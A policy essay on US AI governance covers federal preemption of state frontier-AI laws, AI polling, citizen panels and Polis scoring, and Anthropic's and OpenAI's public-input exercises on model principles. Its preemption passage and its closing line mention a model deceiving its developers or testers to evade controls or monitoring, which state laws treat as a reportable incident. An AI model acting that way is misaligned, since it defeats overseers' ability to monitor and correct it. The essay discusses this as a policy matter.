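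The democratic argument for a national rule is that state laws on frontier AI affect models used by people in other states who have no say in them. The states with such laws, California, New York and Illinois, have about a fifth of the country's people. But a national ceiling would let a Congress that can't agree on strong rules stop states that can. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, so senators of both parties were unwilling to override the states without replacing their laws with federal rules.

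Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the June draft with the state laws it would have overridden. The draft was stricter in one respect, because an incident could count even if nobody had yet suffered harm. But unlike the state laws, it did not count a model's use of deception to evade its developer's controls or monitoring as a critical safety incident. Overriding those laws would therefore have removed a duty to report one of the clearest signs of misalignment.

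The draft also shows how hard it is to separate development from use. If a state requires chatbots to respond safely to suicidal users, a developer may have to retrain its model, and a court would have to decide whether the state had regulated development. OpenAI wants Congress to override state laws on "the same frontier safety risks", wording that would cause similar disputes, as the Institute for Security and Technology warns. A federal floor would avoid most of this litigation. If Congress insists on a ceiling, the ceiling should take effect only when the federal overseer is working.

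### What polls can show

Politicians on every side cite polls about AI. Newsweek reports a Quinnipiac University poll in which 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent did not trust the leaders of AI companies. Quinnipiac is not promoting an AI bill, but "guardrails" could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Kalkar and colleagues cite a Quinnipiac result that is more useful because the question mentioned a drawback. It found that 86 per cent favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed development.

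Fathom's polling calls for more caution, partly because Fathom sponsored California's law on independent verification organizations. It found that 67 per cent of Americans had a positive impression of these organizations and that 70 per cent considered them an important first step. Few respondents can have had a view of them before the pollster described them, so the description probably had a large effect on the answers. Fathom also found that 56 per cent would trust independent experts to develop guardrails, but the question doesn't distinguish developing guardrails from checking compliance with them.

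Hickok and Rotenberg, who run an organisation that campaigns on AI policy, cite exit polls in which more than half of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. That figure would include both voters angry about electricity bills and voters afraid of losing control of AI. The polls are good evidence that the public wants some outside check, but little evidence of which of the competing designs it would prefer.

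### How citizen panels and public-input exercises work

A citizens' panel gives a small group time to learn about a subject, whereas most people answer polls without having studied it. Organisers usually invite thousands of randomly chosen households, then draw the members by lot from those who accept, matching the population's mix of age, sex, education and region. The members question experts and advocates, discuss the subject in small groups with a facilitator, and vote on recommendations.

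Public-input exercises involve more people but ask less of them. In Polis, an online tool, participants write short statements and vote on one another's. Software sorts the participants into groups that tend to vote alike, then looks for statements that every group supports. With two groups, the score for a statement is roughly

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B).

Suppose group A has 80 per cent of the participants and group B has the rest. If 95 per cent of group A and 20 per cent of group B agree with a statement, 80 per cent of all participants agree, but the score is 0.19 (0.95 × 0.20). A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports scores 0.49 (0.70 × 0.70). Organisers who use this method are therefore making a value judgement to favour compromise over a large majority's preference.

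### Whether public input has changed the rules for models

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, used Polis to ask roughly 1,000 Americans what principles an AI should follow. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers removed some statements, merged similar ones, and turned those with broad support into a constitution, Anthropic's name for the principles it uses in training. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in the constitution Anthropic had written itself. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on access for disabled people.

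Anthropic then trained one small model on each version. The two models performed about equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the one trained on the public's version showed less social bias. This suggests that public input need not make a model worse. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the public wants, because the researchers chose which statements to keep and participants could not discuss them with each other.

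The exercise, called Collective Constitutional AI, had a small effect on Anthropic's products. When Anthropic released Claude 3 in 2024, it said it had added a principle on respect for disability rights from this research. In January 2026 it replaced the list of principles with a long document explaining how Claude should act and why. Anthropic said it had consulted outside experts and earlier Claude models on that document, but it did not put it to a public panel or vote. It's hard to trace anything in the new constitution to the 2023 participants.

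In 2023 OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design democratic ways of deciding how AI should behave, then set up a team to build on their work. In 2025 it asked about 1,000 people in several countries to rank different answers to contentious questions, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and declined to make others.

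That gave the participants more direct influence than Anthropic's participants had, but only over details and only where OpenAI agreed. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation, and dropped much of the detailed style guidance. It said that more capable models need judgement in situations the instructions don't cover. A rewrite that large can remove changes that participants prompted, and no rule requires OpenAI to consult them again.

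Later assemblies have been more deliberative. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss AI chatbots, but Meta kept the final decision. In 2024, a panel of 60 randomly chosen residents of Belgium spent three weekends on AI and sent recommendations to politicians.

Taiwan's assembly of March 2024 had a clearer effect. The government sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers and chose about 450 people to discuss online fraud, including fake celebrity advertisements made with AI. That summer, parliament passed a law that imposed new duties on advertising platforms. Online fraud was a narrower subject than alignment and already unpopular with the public, so the government might have acted anyway. But the participants were advising people who could change the law, unlike those in the companies' exercises,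 who were advising the companies whose rules they wanted to change.

### Whether citizens' decisions should bind

A company that only has to listen to suggestions can adopt just the ones that suit it, and governments do this too. In 2019 President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's citizens' climate convention "without filter". The convention's 150 members made 149 proposals, but the government weakened or dropped many of them. The members later gave the government's response an average mark of 3.3 out of 10.

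Randomly chosen citizens also have some advantages over legislators and experts. They don't need campaign donations, and companies can't spend years building relationships with them because nobody knows in advance who will be chosen. On a question of values, a group that has heard both sides for three weekends may represent the public better than a company's policy team.

Voters can't remove a citizens' panel, so making its decisions binding would create another body that nobody controls. The organisers choose the question and the witnesses, and the people who accept an invitation are probably more interested in politics than those who refuse. A panel of Americans would also have a weak claim to decide how a model should behave in Nigeria or Japan.

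Small panels also make mistakes by chance. If 55 per cent of the public would support a proposal after the same discussion, a random panel of 60 would still fail to give it a majority about a quarter of the time. A two-thirds threshold reduces the risk of approving a proposal that lacks majority support, but many popular proposals would also fail. If the public were evenly divided, a panel of 60 would reach two-thirds in favour less than 1 per cent of the time.

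In Ireland, an assembly of 99 citizens recommended legalising abortion in 2017, and 66 per cent of voters supported the change in a referendum the next year. The United States has no national referendums, so Congress would have to decide instead. It could promise to vote on a citizen panel's recommendation within, say, 90 days. A company could similarly commit in its charter to adopt a recommendation with two-thirds support or publish its reasons for refusing.

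A duty to respond to citizen panels seems better than making their decisions fully binding, at least until panels have a longer record. Citizens could usefully decide how much risk of disaster a promised medical cure would justify, but they should not vote on factual findings, such as whether a model deceived its testers.
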